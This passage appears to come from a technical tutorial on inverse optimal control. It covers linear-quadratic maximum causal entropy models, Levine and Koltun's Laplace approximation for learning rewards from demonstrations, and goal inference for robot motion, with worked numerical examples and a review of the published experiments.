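For most tasks each of those smaller integrals is still hard, because $V_{t+1}$ can have any shape. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, $V_{t+1}$ is always quadratic. Substituting a linear function into a quadratic gives another quadratic, so $Q_t$ is quadratic in the state and action together. Its exponential is a Gaussian, up to a constant factor. Integrating a Gaussian over some of its variables leaves a Gaussian in the others, so integrating over the action and taking the logarithm gives a $V_t$ that is quadratic in the state, and the same calculation works for the previous time step.

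### Two steps by hand

A hand starts at position $x_0$ on a line and makes two moves, so that $x_1=x_0+u_0$ and $x_2=x_1+u_1$. The total cost is

$$\tfrac12(u_0^2+u_1^2)+\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot x_2^2$$

which charges for effort at both steps and for the final distance from a target at zero. Let β = 1.

Start with the last action. From $x_1$, the remaining cost is $\tfrac12u_1^2+2(x_1+u_1)^2$. Completing the square turns this into

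$$\tfrac12\cdot5\,(u_1+0.8x_1)^2+\tfrac12\cdot0.8\,x_1^2$$

The first term makes $u_1$ Gaussian with mean $-0.8x_1$ and variance 1/5 = 0.2. Integrating over $u_1$ replaces that term with a constant, so the cost of being at $x_1$ is $\tfrac12\cdot0.8\,x_1^2$ plus that constant.

For the first action, the relevant cost is now $\tfrac12u_0^2+\tfrac12\cdot0.8(x_0+u_0)^2$. Its second derivative with respect to $u_0$ is 1.8, so $u_0$ has variance 1/1.8 = 0.556, and its mean is $-0.444x_0$. If the hand starts at 9, it moves on average to 5 and then to 1. It stops short of the target because the extra effort of covering the last unit of distance would outweigh the benefit.

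| Starting from $x_0=9$ | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean action | −4 | −4 |
| Curvature of the cost | 1.8 | 5 |
| Variance given the current position | 0.556 | 0.2 |
| Variance across repeated trials | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The two actions have the same mean but different variances around what the policy prescribes for the current position. For the second action, this variance is 0.2. Across repeated trials, however, the second action varies as much as the first, because it also corrects 80% of any error in the first. An analyst who pools second actions without looking at $x_1$ would therefore miss the difference the model predicts. The difference is easier to see in the positions, whose variance falls from 0.556 after the first move to 0.222 after the second.

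Integrating over both actions at once confirms the result. The matrix of second derivatives of the cost is

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is 9, the product of the two curvatures 1.8 and 5. The normalizer is $2\pi/\sqrt9$ times the exponential of minus the lowest possible cost, which is 18. The average cost exceeds that minimum by 1, as the formula $d/(2\beta)$ requires for two action dimensions.

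### The general formulas

With several joints the numbers become matrices. Let the dynamics be $x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t+\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. Let the cost at each step be $\tfrac12x^\top Cx+\tfrac12u^\top Du$, and let the final cost be $\tfrac12x^\top P_Tx$. Suppose that $V_{t+1}(x)=-\tfrac12x^\top P_{t+1}x$ plus a constant. Collecting the terms in $u$ and completing the square gives

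$$Q_t(x,u)=-\tfrac12(u+K_tx)^\top H_t(u+K_tx)-\tfrac12x^\top P_tx+\text{const}$$

with

$$H_t=D+G^\top P_{t+1}G,\qquad K_t=H_t^{-1}G^\top P_{t+1}F,\qquad P_t=C+F^\top P_{t+1}(F-GK_t)$$

The integral over $u$ involves only the first term. With $m$ action dimensions it equals $(2\pi/\beta)^{m/2}/\sqrt{\det H_t}$, whatever the state, so $V_t$ is again quadratic with matrix $P_t$. The policy is

$$\pi_t(u\mid x)=\mathcal N\left(-K_tx,\ (\beta H_t)^{-1}\right)$$

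The recursion for $P_t$ is the Riccati equation of ordinary optimal control, and neither β nor the noise covariance appears in it. The mean action is therefore the optimal controller's action. The action's covariance is the inverse of the product of β and the curvature of the action's cost. These formulas assume a reference measure that is constant in $u$, so equal volumes of actions get equal weight before costs are considered.

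The model needs only a small change to handle a target away from zero. In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart append a constant 1 to the state, which lets a quadratic cost include linear terms.

The exact solution for a linear system with the arm's 14 state dimensions and seven commands takes well under a million multiplications for 50 steps, compared with the $5\times10^{22}$ terms needed for the coarse grid.

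### Where the model predicts variability

The matrix $H_t$ is the sum of $D$, the direct cost of effort, and $G^\top P_{t+1}G$, the cost of where the action leads, assuming the person responds sensibly afterward. The variance of the action is small where errors add a lot of cost and large where later steps can correct them.

In the two-step example, an error of size δ in the first action adds $2.5\delta^2$ to the cost if the second action is not adjusted, but only $0.9\delta^2$ with the best correction. No later action can correct an error in the last action, so that error adds the full $2.5\delta^2$. The pattern extends to ten steps with the same costs, where the first action has a variance of 0.90 and the last three have variances of 0.69, 0.56 and 0.2. No action's variance can exceed 1 here, because effort alone makes the curvature at least 1.

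Variance also depends on direction. Suppose two muscles move the hand in a single step, so that $x_1=x_0+u_1+u_2$, with the same effort cost for each muscle and the same penalty at the end. The variance is 0.22 for the sum of the two commands and 2 for their difference. Only the sum affects where the hand lands, so the model predicts that people control the sum tightly and let the difference vary. Measurements of human movement can test this prediction.

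The mean action depends only on the ratio of the endpoint cost to the effort cost, while the variance also depends on their size. Doubling both costs leaves every mean action unchanged and halves every variance. If a person corrects 80% of the remaining distance on the last step, with a variance of 0.2, then β times the effort weight must be 1 and β times the endpoint weight must be 4. Because the size of the costs is inferred from the variance, an analyst who is wrong about the source of the variability will get the size wrong even if the ratio is right.

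### Fitting the costs, and early uses

A quadratic cost is linear in the entries of its matrices, so the gradient from the general Boltzmann model applies. The features are products of two state or action variables, such as squared velocity. A forward pass computes the expected features by carrying the Gaussian mean and covariance from one step to the next. The whole calculation is exact and requires no sampling.

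As with any reward linear in its features, the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's average performance. An engineer can often do better by using only the policy's mean actions. This leaves the average movement unchanged and reduces the variation around it, which cannot raise a quadratic cost that penalizes deviations.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter in 2010. They generated five flawed hovering trajectories of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. A competing method searched for a cost that made the demonstrations optimal, but it performed poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched them. The controller from the causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost. The test favored this model because the demonstrator was a linear-quadratic controller with added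 noise.

Software that makes on-screen targets easier to click has to guess which target a person is heading for. In *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) fitted a model to recorded cursor movements, treating them as approximate solutions to a control problem, and used it to predict the target. Their method computes a policy for every candidate target, multiplies the probabilities each policy assigns to the actions seen so far, and applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each target.

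In the two-step example, suppose there are two equally likely targets, 3 units to the left and 3 units to the right of the start. The mean first action is 1.33 units toward the chosen target, with a variance of 0.556. A first move of only half a unit to the right raises the probability of the right-hand target from 50% to 92%.

Monfort and colleagues applied the approach to hand movements in three dimensions, using 120 depth-camera videos of activities such as making cereal and taking medicine. They fitted a separate cost function for each of nine types of movement, including reaching, pouring and drinking. When the boundaries between movements were known, the model identified the type correctly 81% of the time from the first fifth of a movement and 100% of the time from the whole movement. An earlier method reached 86% from the whole movement, but the comparison is loose because Monfort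 and colleagues merged some categories and split another, and their test set had only 63 movements. Predictions for the whole test set took about one second.

A model can rank targets well even if it gets the scatter around each path wrong, so accurate target predictions are weak evidence that it describes human variability correctly. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models*, point out that training a model to give observed trajectories a high likelihood can worsen its goal predictions. They trained directly for goal prediction and got better results on pointing and on the same activity videos.

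Later work also extended the theory to more than one person. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) applied the principle to equilibrium strategies in sequential games. Mehr, Wang and colleagues derived a Riccati algorithm for several noisy agents who affect one another. The algorithm is exact for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

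### When outcomes depend on luck

With random dynamics, the causal policy and the exponential-of-reward distribution over trajectories come apart. In the causal recursion, Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance changes very little. It lowers the expected value by the same amount for every action, so the policy stays the same. Weighting whole trajectories by $\exp(\beta R(\tau))$ and by the probability of their random events has a different effect. It replaces the expected next value with

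$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\beta V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}))\mid x,u\right]$$

which is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]$ and gives extra weight to lucky outcomes.

Suppose the hand is at 9 with one command left, and a random disturbance ε with mean 0 and variance 1 will also move it. Effort and endpoint costs are as before. The causal policy gives an average command of −7.2, which brings the hand to 1.8 on average. The trajectory distribution is proportional to

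$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2-\tfrac12u^2-2(9+u+\varepsilon)^2\right)$$

The disturbance plays the same role in this formula as a second command, so the answer is the same as in the two-step example. The average command and the average disturbance are both −4. The model predicts that chance will produce half the movement, although a disturbance that large is four standard deviations from its mean. A person who actually chose commands this way would end up at 5 on average.

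Gleave and Toyer give a case in which the difference is dangerous. A safe path leads to a reward of 1, and a shortcut leads to either 1 or −100 with equal probability. In a simplified version without discounting and with β = 1, the trajectory model gives the shortcut a probability of about one third, because the successful shortcut trajectory has the same reward as the safe one but half its weight. Raising β leaves this probability at about one third. With β = 1, the causal policy gives the shortcut a probability of about $10^{-22}$, because its expected reward is −49.5.

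Ziebart and colleagues describe the trajectory model as one in which a person chooses the next state but incurs a penalty equal to the log-probability of that transition. In 2010 they compared this model with the causal model on a simulated pursuit game, in which three agents moved around a small grid and their moves sometimes failed. The causal model predicted the agents' actions more accurately.

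The mistake also affects inferred rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask what happens when demonstrations come from a causal policy and the learner fits the trajectory model. If the reward may vary over time, the fit can be perfect. But up to a constant at each step, the fitted reward is

$$r_t(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\mid x,u\right]-V_t(x)$$

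rather than $r_t$. It already includes the future consequences of each action. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a tacit assumption that the demonstrator is myopic.

For the last command in the noisy example, the fitted reward is $-2.5(u+0.8x)^2$ plus a constant. It penalizes any departure from the rule "cover 80% of the remaining distance", without separating the cost of effort from the cost of inaccuracy. The fitted reward predicts behavior perfectly until the environment changes. If each command became half as effective, the average command under the true costs would be $-x$, but the fitted reward would still predict $-0.8x$.

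Using the causal policy avoids this error, but one policy is still compatible with many rewards. For a one-dimensional linear-quadratic task with an infinite horizon, Cao and colleagues show that the quadratic rewards consistent with a given policy form a family with three free numbers, one of which is a constant that doesn't affect behavior. Observing two people with the same reward but different discount rates determines the other two numbers. The two-step example had no such ambiguity because its cost was assumed to depend only on the effort at each step and the distance at the end.

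Their formulas also allow noise that grows with the state or the command. The causal policy stays Gaussian, but its mean changes. If the last command $u$ in the example also caused random displacement with a standard deviation of $0.5|u|$, the average command from 9 would be −6 instead of −7.2, because larger commands would be less precise.

### What a quadratic cannot represent

Every trajectory distribution in this family is a single Gaussian. Suppose a person walks around a chair, passing 30 cm to the left of its center half the time and 30 cm to the right the other half. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centered on the chair and puts 26% of the paths within 10 cm of the chair's center, although the person never walks there.

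Adding a quadratic cost for being near the chair does not solve the problem, because that cost keeps falling as the person moves farther away. If the last step of the example has a repulsion from zero instead of an attraction to it, the cost is $\tfrac12u_1^2-\tfrac12a\,x_2^2$ and the curvature is $1-a$. Once $a$ reaches 1, effort no longer outweighs the benefit of distance and the normalizer is infinite. A real obstacle matters only nearby, and a quadratic cost cannot represent that.

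The exact solution also doesn't account for limits on commands. The mean command grows without bound, in proportion to the distance from the target. If the hand in the two-step example could not produce a command larger than 3, 91% of the first actions predicted from a start at 9 would be impossible. Clipping those commands to the limit makes the policy non-Gaussian, and the value one step earlier is then no longer quadratic.

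Contact violates the assumption of linear dynamics. A command that lowers a finger through the air produces force but almost no motion once the finger touches a table. One pair of matrices $F$ and $G$ cannot describe both situations. Even an arm that touches nothing is nonlinear, because the hand's position depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, note that computing the soft action value exactly is not feasible for general dynamics and rewards.

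However, a smooth nonlinear task has approximately linear dynamics and quadratic costs near any one trajectory, so Levine and Koltun apply the same formulas locally.

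## The Laplace approximation around a demonstration

For a nonlinear task, Levine and Koltun replace the normalizer with the integral of a Gaussian that matches the exponentiated reward near the demonstrated trajectory. This Laplace approximation needs only the slope and curvature of the reward at that trajectory, so it avoids the grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of joints.

### Deriving the likelihood

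Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so the starting state and the action sequence $u$ fix the whole trajectory. Let $r(u)$ be the total reward multiplied by β, and let $d$ be the number of entries in $u$, which is 350 for the seven-joint arm over 50 steps. The density of the demonstrated actions is

$$p(u)=\frac{\exp(r(u))}{\int\exp(r(\tilde u))\,d\tilde u}$$

where $\tilde u$ runs over everything the person could have done. The numerator is easy to compute. For the denominator, replace the reward with its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration:

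$$r(\tilde u)\approx r(u)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta,\qquad \delta=\tilde u-u$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward at the demonstration (not a target, as in the reaching task), and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The factor $\exp(r(u))$ now appears above and below the line and cancels. To integrate what remains, complete the square:

$$g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta=\tfrac12(\delta+H^{-1}g)^\top H(\delta+H^{-1}g)-\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g$$

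If the reward curves downward in every direction, $-H$ is positive definite and the exponential of the squared part is an unnormalized Gaussian. Its integral is $(2\pi)^{d/2}/\sqrt{|-H|}$, where the bars denote a determinant. Dividing by the whole integral and taking the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

Levine and Koltun's paper has $\log|H|$ in this formula, but the determinant should be $|-H|$, as in the line before it. The two determinants are equal when $d$ is even and have opposite signs when $d$ is odd. For a single action with a curvature of −4, the printed version would take the logarithm of −4.

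### What the gradient and the curvature contribute

The quadratic peaks at $\delta=-H^{-1}g$, where the reward is $-\frac12g^\top H^{-1}g$ higher than at the demonstration. The gradient term is the negative of this difference, which is the reward the person missed by not being at the peak. It is zero when the demonstration is at the peak and negative otherwise.

The curvature term, $\frac12\log|-H|$, is larger for a steeper peak. A steep peak has few good alternatives around it, so the model concentrates more probability on the demonstration. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) applies the same idea to robot motion. If a robot can take either of two passages, it should take the narrower one, because an observer can then predict the rest of its path more accurately.

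The gradient term alone would favor a reward of zero everywhere, as dropping the normalizer did in the reaching task. The curvature term rules this out because it goes to minus infinity as the reward flattens. Multiplying the reward by a constant $c$ multiplies the gradient term by $c$ and adds $\frac d2\log c$ to the curvature term. The likelihood is highest when $c$ makes the average missed reward equal to $d/2$, the value that a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts. But if every demonstration sits exactly on a peak, the missed reward is zero and the likelihood keeps rising with $c$. Perfect demonstrations can thus determine the shape of the reward, but its scale has no upper limit unless the analyst adds a prior.

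In the reaching task the formula is exact. Write the target as $a^*$, so that $r(a)=-\beta w\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$. The gradient is $-2\beta w(a-a^*)$ and $-H$ is $2\beta w$ times the identity matrix. Then

$$\mathcal L=-\beta w\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2+\tfrac d2\log(2\beta w)-\tfrac d2\log2\pi=-\beta w\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2-\log\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta w}\right)^{d/2}$$

and the last term is the logarithm of the normalizer found earlier. With $w$ = 1 per cm², β = 2 and a hand that lands 0.5 cm from the target on a flat table, both routes give a density of 0.39 per cm². The match doesn't depend on where the hand lands, because a quadratic is its own second-order expansion. The same is true of every linear-quadratic task.

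### Cost and the linearized version

Most of the computation time is spent solving a linear system to find $H^{-1}g$. This time grows as the cube of both the path length and the number of action dimensions. For the seven-joint arm, the system has 350 variables, so solving it takes about 350 cubed, or 43 million, operations, which is a small fraction of a second on a laptop. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the time by eight.

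To handle longer movements, Levine and Koltun split the Hessian into three parts. The first is the direct curvature of the reward in the actions. The second is the reward's curvature in the states, carried back to the actions through the derivatives of the dynamics. The third multiplies the reward's slope in the states by the curvature of the dynamics, and it can link every action to every other. Dropping the third part amounts to linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration. The remaining matrices have a block structure that lets an algorithm process them with one pass in each direction along the trajectory, so computation time grows linearly with the number of steps.

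Running the exact linear-quadratic recursion on the local matrices also gives the same numbers. In Levine and Koltun's experiments, the linear-time algorithm, the recursion and the full Hessian all gave similar results.

These methods learn the weights θ of a reward built from features, such as closeness to other cars, using only the reward's derivatives at the demonstrations. The learned weights apply wherever the features do, whereas a quadratic cost fitted around one reach gives little information about what the person wants elsewhere. The features' derivatives don't depend on θ, so they need computing only once.

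For a reward that is linear in θ, the approximate log-likelihood is concave, like the exact one, but only where $-H$ is positive definite. The difficulty is finding a starting point in that region.

### When the demonstration lies in a valley

Suppose a person points a forearm that turns freely, with reward $r=10\cos\varphi$, where φ is the angle from the best direction. The curvature is $-10\cos\varphi$, which is negative up to 90 degrees. At 120 degrees it is +5, so the local quadratic rises without limit in both directions and its exponential has no finite integral. The term $\log|-H|$ is then the logarithm of −5, which is not a real number. In higher dimensions, a positive determinant does not guarantee a finite integral, because two upward-curving directions can make the determinant positive while the integral still diverges.

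A good reward function would avoid this, but the arbitrary weights an optimizer starts with often put some demonstration in a valley. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero everywhere and whose Hessian is minus the identity matrix. No actual function has both properties, since a function without slope has no curvature, but the feature is just a computational device for adding its weight $\theta_r$ to every diagonal entry of $-H$. The algorithm doubles $\theta_r$ until $-H$ is positive definite for all the demonstrations. For the forearm at 120 degrees, weights of 1, 2 and 4 are too small and 8 is enough.

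The optimizer must then bring $\theta_r$ back to zero; otherwise it would solve a different problem. If it does this too quickly, the Hessians become nearly singular and the computation becomes unstable. Levine and Koltun use the augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of maximization problems with the added penalty $-\frac12\mu\theta_r^2+\lambda\theta_r$. After each one, the method replaces λ with $\lambda-\mu\theta_r$ and also multiplies μ by 10 if $\theta_r$ has not fallen. Meanwhile, the weights on the real features change until those features supply the downward curvature themselves. If no combination of the real features can supply it, the likelihood is undefined for every θ.

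### The 2012 experiments

Levine and Koltun compared two versions of their algorithm with two earlier methods. One version learns a weighted sum of features, and the other learns a nonlinear function of them with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that interpolates smoothly between learned values. The earlier methods were maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a grid and a method by Dvijotham and Todorov that learns a value function directly.

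In the navigation task, a point moves across a plane in continuous steps. The reward has a peak in the middle and four pits around it, and each step carries a penalty equal to the square of its length. An optimizer generated the globally optimal demonstrations by searching a discretized version of the task and then refining the path, and the locally optimal ones by improving a random initial path until no small change helped. The researchers scored each learned reward by how much true reward a planner would lose by following it from 32 new starting points.

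Both versions of the local method converged to the correct behavior, whether the demonstrations were globally or only locally optimal. Grid-based maximum entropy did not converge with locally optimal demonstrations, however many there were. This is strong evidence that locally optimal demonstrations cause errors in a method that assumes global optimality, but weaker evidence about people, because the demonstrations satisfied the local method's assumption by construction.

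The researchers then simulated planar robot arms with a growing number of links, each of which adds two dimensions to the state. The grid method was intractable beyond two links. The value-function method's running time grew exponentially, while the local method's grew slowly, with little loss in reward quality.

The last test used human demonstrations in a driving simulator with continuous steering, gas and brakes. The algorithm learned three driving styles, each from sixteen 13-second examples. The table compares paths generated from the learned rewards with human drives not used in training. The two right-hand columns add up the time spent within two car lengths of another car, so some values exceed 13 seconds.

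| Style | Path | Average speed | Time behind | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The styles are easy to tell apart in the learned paths, although the learned tailgater drives 18 km/h too slowly. The comparison is lenient because the table mostly measures things that could be rewarded or penalized directly through the features, which were speed, distance from the lane center and closeness to other cars on each side.

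### Expanding at the demonstration or at the optimum

Textbook versions of Laplace's method expand at the maximum of the density, where the gradient is zero. Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation*, give conditions for this to work. The maximum must be unique and lie in the interior of the space, every distant point must have clearly lower density, and the density must be smooth at the maximum with a nonsingular Hessian. The relative error of the approximated integral then shrinks in proportion to 1/β as β grows and the density concentrates.

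The forearm example shows how quickly the approximation's error shrinks as β grows, and how expanding around a point other than the best angle changes the result. The exact normalizer is a standard Bessel function. Expanding around the best angle gives a normalizer that is 14% too low for β = 1, 1.3% too low for β = 10 and 0.1% too low for β = 100. With β = 10, a demonstration typically misses the best angle by about 18 degrees. The table gives the logarithm of the density per radian for such a demonstration.

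| Angle from the best direction | Exact | Expanded at the demonstration | Expanded at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 30° | −1.12 | −1.28 | −1.11 |
| 60° | −4.78 | −7.61 | −4.77 |
| 120° | −14.78 | Undefined | −14.77 |

At 60 degrees the reward has begun to flatten, so a parabola fitted there peaks too far away and too high. This makes the demonstration seem 17 times less likely than it is. Expanding at the optimum avoids this problem and gives the same error for every demonstration, but that error still accumulates with dimension. For 350 independent angles of this kind, the normalizer would be too low by a factor of about 100, which distorts the inferred reward to the extent that the factor changes with θ.

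The more accurate expansion requires searching for the optimal trajectory under every candidate reward. Expanding at the demonstration requires no search, and if the person took an unusual route, it compares the demonstration with nearby trajectories instead of with the best route overall.

#### Inferring a goal from half a movement

Expanding at the optimum is attractive when the cost function is known and only the goal is uncertain. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) faced this problem in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, where people steered a robot arm by remote control and the robot tried to infer what they were reaching for. Their later *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014) gives the derivation and notes that Levine and Koltun proposed the approximation independently.

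Let the hand start at $S$ and have reached $Q$, let $\xi$ be the path so far, and let $C$ be its cost. Under the Boltzmann model the probability of this beginning, given a goal $G$, is the total weight of all paths to $G$ that begin with $\xi$, divided by the total weight of all paths from $S$ to $G$:

$$P(\xi\mid G)\propto\exp(-C(\xi))\,\frac{\int_{Q\to G}\exp(-C)}{\int_{S\to G}\exp(-C)}$$

Both integrals run over infinitely many paths. Dragan and Srinivasa replace each with a constant times $\exp(-V_G)$, where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. If the cost is quadratic the Hessian is constant, and the constants drop out of the comparison between goals. The optimal cost alone then stands in for the integral, a shortcut that some Bayesian methods take even where the constants differ. The result is

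$$P(G\mid\xi)\propto P(G)\exp\big(-[C(\xi)+V_G(Q)-V_G(S)]\big)$$

The bracket is the extra cost of having come this way if the person is heading for $G$.

Suppose two objects stand 30 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. Halfway through a one-second reach, the hand is halfway to the right-hand object. The cost is half the squared speed, added up over time. The extra cost is zero for the object on the right and 200 cm²/s for the one on the left. If β times that difference is 2, the right-hand object has an 88% probability of being the target.

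In *Assistive Teleoperation*, an extended abstract from 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa report that the sum of squared velocities works well in practice as the cost. But people's expectations about motion can vary more than a single cost function allows. In the 2014 paper, online participants expected a straight reach from a point on a screen and from a human arm, but not reliably from a two-armed robot. The researchers asked five more people how the robot would reach and got five different answers.

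### Two routes around an obstacle

In the earlier example, a person walks around a chair, passing 30 cm to either side equally often. If the paths on each side scatter with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the true density at the middle of the left route is half the peak of a Gaussian with that standard deviation, or 0.040 per cm. The Laplace approximation around a path on the left does not account for the route on the right, so it assigns all the probability to the left and gives 0.080 per cm, twice the correct value.

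*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of shared control, notes that collision avoidance often leaves several equally good trajectories. Dragan and Srinivasa saw this in their users, some of whom steered the arm above obstacles while others went around.

A factor of two cancels if it applies under every candidate reward function, but it matters when the candidates disagree about the other route. Suppose the two sides are equally good under reward A and the right side is 10 units worse under reward B, while both rewards have the same slope and curvature along each route. The person walks past the chair ten times and always goes left. Each trip has probability one half under A and nearly 1 under B, so the exact likelihood favors B by a factor of about 1,000. The local likelihood is the same for both. If the person instead goes right five times out of ten, the exact likelihood practically rules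 out B, while the local likelihood is still the same for both.

When the two routes are equally wide but one is better, the local density is too high by a factor of $1+\exp(\Delta)$, where Δ is how much better the other route is than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrated route is 5 units worse, the local density is about 150 times too high.

Expanding around the computed optimum has a version of the same problem. Suppose a person can reach object A around either side of an obstacle but object B by only one path, and the hand goes left along a path that is equally efficient for both. Half the people heading for A would have gone right, so the correct probability of A is one third. Approximating each integral using only one optimal path gives one half.

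Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains*, measured this kind of error on 45 simulated trajectories through five scenes, each with obstacles and three possible goals. The data included different paths where several were plausible. They compared the Laplace method with a sampling method that tracks 600 candidate trajectories at once. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

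| Share of the path observed | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true goal, Laplace | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the true goal, sampling | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Brier score, Laplace | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, sampling | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Early on, the Laplace method gives the true goal at least as much probability on average as the other method does, but it often gives a wrong goal high probability. Its Brier score is therefore no better than the 0.67 it would get by assigning equal probability to three goals. By the halfway point, it scores better than the other method. Multiple routes may not explain the whole gap, since the Laplace version also left out observation noise.

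One remedy is to model the choice of route separately from the variation within each route. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses two Boltzmann distributions, one over plans and one over the ways of carrying out each plan, with a separate β for each. A plan gets more weight if it leaves room for many low-cost executions. For the chair, this means one Gaussian on each side, each with half the probability, which gives the correct density. But this requires finding all the routes first.

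### Is local optimality enough?

Levine and Koltun regard the restriction to one route as an advantage. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. If we assume the driver's behavior is globally optimal, we have to account for the detour, and may infer that the driver likes the streets along it. The local method learns from the turns without inferring anything from the choice of route. In tasks with many joints, people may only be able to demonstrate locally optimal behavior.

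This argument is good when the choice of route reflects habit or ignorance, but it fails when the person chose the route for a reason. If someone always carries a full cup the long way around a laptop, the detour suggests that they want to keep the cup away from the laptop. A local expansion captures that preference only if the laptop also affects the slope or curvature of the reward along the longer path. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that, because their method assumes only that each example is locally optimal, other methods can learn more from each example when the examples are globally optimal.

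An analyst can check which case applies by comparing demonstrations from several people, or from one person on several days. If the demonstrations follow the same route even though another is equally short, the choice of route probably carries information that the local likelihood ignores.

### Kinks, jumps and limits

The method needs a reward with useful first and second derivatives. Levine and Koltun note that finite differences can replace formulas for the derivatives, but that the method is poorly suited to discontinuous features. The reach that earned 0 within 1 cm of the target and −5 outside it is an extreme case. The slope and curvature of its reward are zero almost everywhere, so the curvature term is the logarithm of zero almost anywhere the hand lands.

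A cost proportional to distance rather than to its square has a kink at the target. If missing by $x$ centimeters costs $2|x|$, with β = 1, the true density at the target is 1 per cm. The Laplace formula can't be applied directly because the curvature is zero on both sides of the target and undefined at it. Replacing $|x|$ with the smooth function $\sqrt{x^2+\epsilon^2}$ makes the formula computable, but the approximation gets worse as the smooth function gets closer to the real cost. With ε = 0.1 cm, the approximate density at the target is 1.8 per cm, while the true density for the smoothed cost is 0.86. With ε = 0.01 cm, they are 5.6 and 0.98.

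Limits on actions violate Schillings and colleagues' condition that the maximum lie in the interior. Suppose the reward for a motor command $u$ is $-\frac12(u-4)^2$, but the motor cannot exceed 3. A person who chooses 3 has done the best they can, but because the slope there is 1, the formula treats the choice as half a unit of reward below the best. It gives a density of 0.24, while the exact density over the allowed commands is 1.53. A fit can raise the approximate likelihood by moving the preferred command down to 3, so the analyst would mistake the motor's limit for what the person wanted. A version of Laplace's method for boundaries uses the slope instead of the curvature in the blocked direction. It gives a density of 1 here, which is much closer, but the analyst has to know which limits were active.

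### People who react to one another

Levine and Koltun's derivation assumes a single person in a deterministic world. According to *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020), two traffic studies used the method anyway to infer drivers' rewards, treating the other cars as obstacles that follow fixed paths. Muench and colleagues extended the method to two agents who respond to each other, still expanding the rewards around the observed data.

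They tested the shortcut on simulated pairs of agents with known rewards. For one agent, the true weights were 0.40, 1.50 and 2.50, and the single-agent method estimated about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95, or about 62%, 69% and 78% of the true values. Because these percentages differ, the method also gets the relative importance of the features wrong, and a change in β cannot account for the error.

A different mismatch mainly changed the scale of the recovered weights. When the simulated agents coordinated perfectly, they could cancel out each other's deviations, and the variance of their actions was 1.9 times as large. This extra variance made their preferences look weaker in a fit that assumed they acted separately, which recovered weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0.

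Muench and colleagues also compared the spread of movements predicted by the local approximation with a solution on a fine grid, for a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. The prediction matched the grid solution for the pedestrian, whose rewards were quadratic. For the car, which also had a nonquadratic reward for interacting with the pedestrian, the approximation predicted too little variation.

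### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Dragan and Srinivasa's goal formula is still used to score how legible a robot's motion is, meaning how early an observer could infer where the robot is going. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) both average the probability of the true goal over the movement, giving more weight to the early part. They both define the cost as path length.

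Path length is not quadratic, however. Sliding a point along a straight path does not change the length, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Laplace argument no longer applies. The formula still ranks goals sensibly by how much of a detour the path would be for each, but the probabilities depend on the units. In the example with two objects, the path would be a 5.4 cm detour on the way to the left-hand object. The right-hand object gets a probability of 99.5% if length is measured in centimeters and 51% if it is measured in meters. The formula as written has no separate β to set the scale, so the choice of unit sets it.

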